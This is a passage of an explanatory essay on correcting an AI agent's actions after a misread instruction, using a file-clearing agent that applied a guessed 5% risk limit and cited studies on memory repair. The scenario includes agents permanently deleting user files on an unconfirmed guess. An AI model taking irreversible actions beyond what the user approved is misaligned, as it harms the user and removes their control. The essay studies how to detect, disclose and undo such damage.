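*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that suits the file-clearing agent. The procedure starts from a stored record known to be faulty and follows logged links to everything that relied on it. It keeps anything with independent support, then reruns the affected steps needed for a corrected answer.

For the agent, suppose the 9 doubtful files are still in the recycle bin. A second agent has also applied the 5% limit to a folder called Projects and permanently deleted four files there, each with a 3% chance of being needed. The repair could go like this:

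1. Pause the Sunday script and any agent still using the 5% limit, then mark that reading as withdrawn.
2. Choose a new reading. "Much less" is vague too, so the agent might take it to mean 1% per file, with anything from 0.1% to 2% plausible, and it must not hide this choice either.
3. Find every decision that used the old reading, including copies in the profile, summaries, code and notes to other agents. The new limit is lower, so only deletions need checking.
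4. Rerun those decisions in a new session. If the agent saw the 5% before it estimated the risks, it should estimate them again, because of anchoring. A file that the user named and asked the agent to delete can stay deleted, since that decision never depended on the limit.
5. Restore what it can, without overwriting newer files that have the same names.
6. Tell the user what it can't restore.

The final message might say:

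> I've replaced the 1 in 20 limit with about 1 in 100 for each file, which is still my guess. I restored nine files from the recycle bin, but I can't restore four that were permanently deleted from Projects, including budget-notes.docx. There's about a 1 in 9 chance that you'll need at least one of those four. The other 25 files I cleared each had about a 1 in 200 chance of being needed, which may still be more than you meant. I've paused the Sunday clear-out until you reply.

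Some actions can only be offset. A trading agent can buy back a stock that it sold, but only at the current price.

The agent should also test the repair. It can start a new session with the updated profile and script, then supply a dummy file with a 3% chance of being needed. If the system deletes that file, a copy of the old limit is still in use somewhere.

Wang and colleagues' results show why this test is worth running. Using GPT-4o on 150 constructed shopping, travel and customer-support cases, their method corrected the answer in 85.3%. When they repeated the last request with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected cases failed again. The rate was 78.1% for stale records, which an update or deletion should have removed. A withdrawn 5% limit left in a profile is that kind of record. Rerunning every step that could be rerun cut repeat failures to 7.1% overall, but took about four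 times as many model calls.

### What the agent has to record

The agent can't find every decision that used the 5% unless it recorded the connection when it made them. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that the system logs which memories each step used, and their method can miss damage where a link is absent. A usable record for the old reading would look like this after the correction:

| Field | Entry |
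|---|---|
| User's exact words | "a small risk of losing something is fine" |
| Reading | Clear a file if the chance of needing it is below 5% |
| Plausible range | 1% to 10% |
| Scope | Each file, over the next year |
| Status | Guessed and never confirmed; withdrawn after "I meant much less risk than that" |
| Replaced by | Reading 2: 1% per file, not confirmed |
| Relied on by | 34 deletions in this folder, 4 in Projects, the Sunday script, one profile entry, one note to another agent |

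Most of the information needed to correct a reading is already in the notes that the agent writes for later steps and other agents. The correction also requires a list of everything that relied on the reading. Each action should store the record's identifier rather than its own copy of "5%", so that withdrawing the reading also stops any script that looks it up.

### Whether the record hardens the guess

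Writing a guess in a table could make it look settled. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the ledger raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.295. Listing several possible readings was far worse, at 1.029, which is a concern for any record that includes a plausible range. Lin and colleagues suggest that a list keeps old readings available unless something removes those the user has ruled out.

Labelling the guess may help. In October 2026, Ding, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Interpretations Persist* with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that answered questions about videos showing where a person was looking. The model received notes on earlier moments, written either as fluent interpretations or under separate headings for what it had observed, what it had inferred, what was uncertain and when the note applied. When the notes came from wrong answers, the fluent version turned a correct answer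 into a wrong one in 13.7% of cases and the separated version in 6.0%. The separated version also kept most of the benefit of notes from correct answers, fixing 47.9% of cases compared with 50.6% for the fluent version.

Those notes described a person's behaviour rather than an instruction, so the result may not apply to risk limits. The agent can also avoid much of the danger by using ordinary code to store most of the record away from the model, and by moving withdrawn readings to an archive that it doesn't consult during normal work.

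When an assistant withdraws a reading, it still needs to replace it. Ding and colleagues tried changing the most relevant note in 117 of the cases where a fluent note had caused an error. Correcting the note fixed 41.0% of the errors, while deleting it fixed 25.6%. They sometimes used the known right answer to write the correction, but an agent has that answer only if the user supplies it.

A structured record may not help the model follow the current request any better than a plain recap does. Zhang and colleagues built a system that tracks which requirements are still active, and it raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, but they couldn't establish that it did better than plain recaps that used as many model calls. However, a recap of what the user wants now doesn't identify the 38 deletions, the script and the profile entry that relied on the agent's earlier reading.
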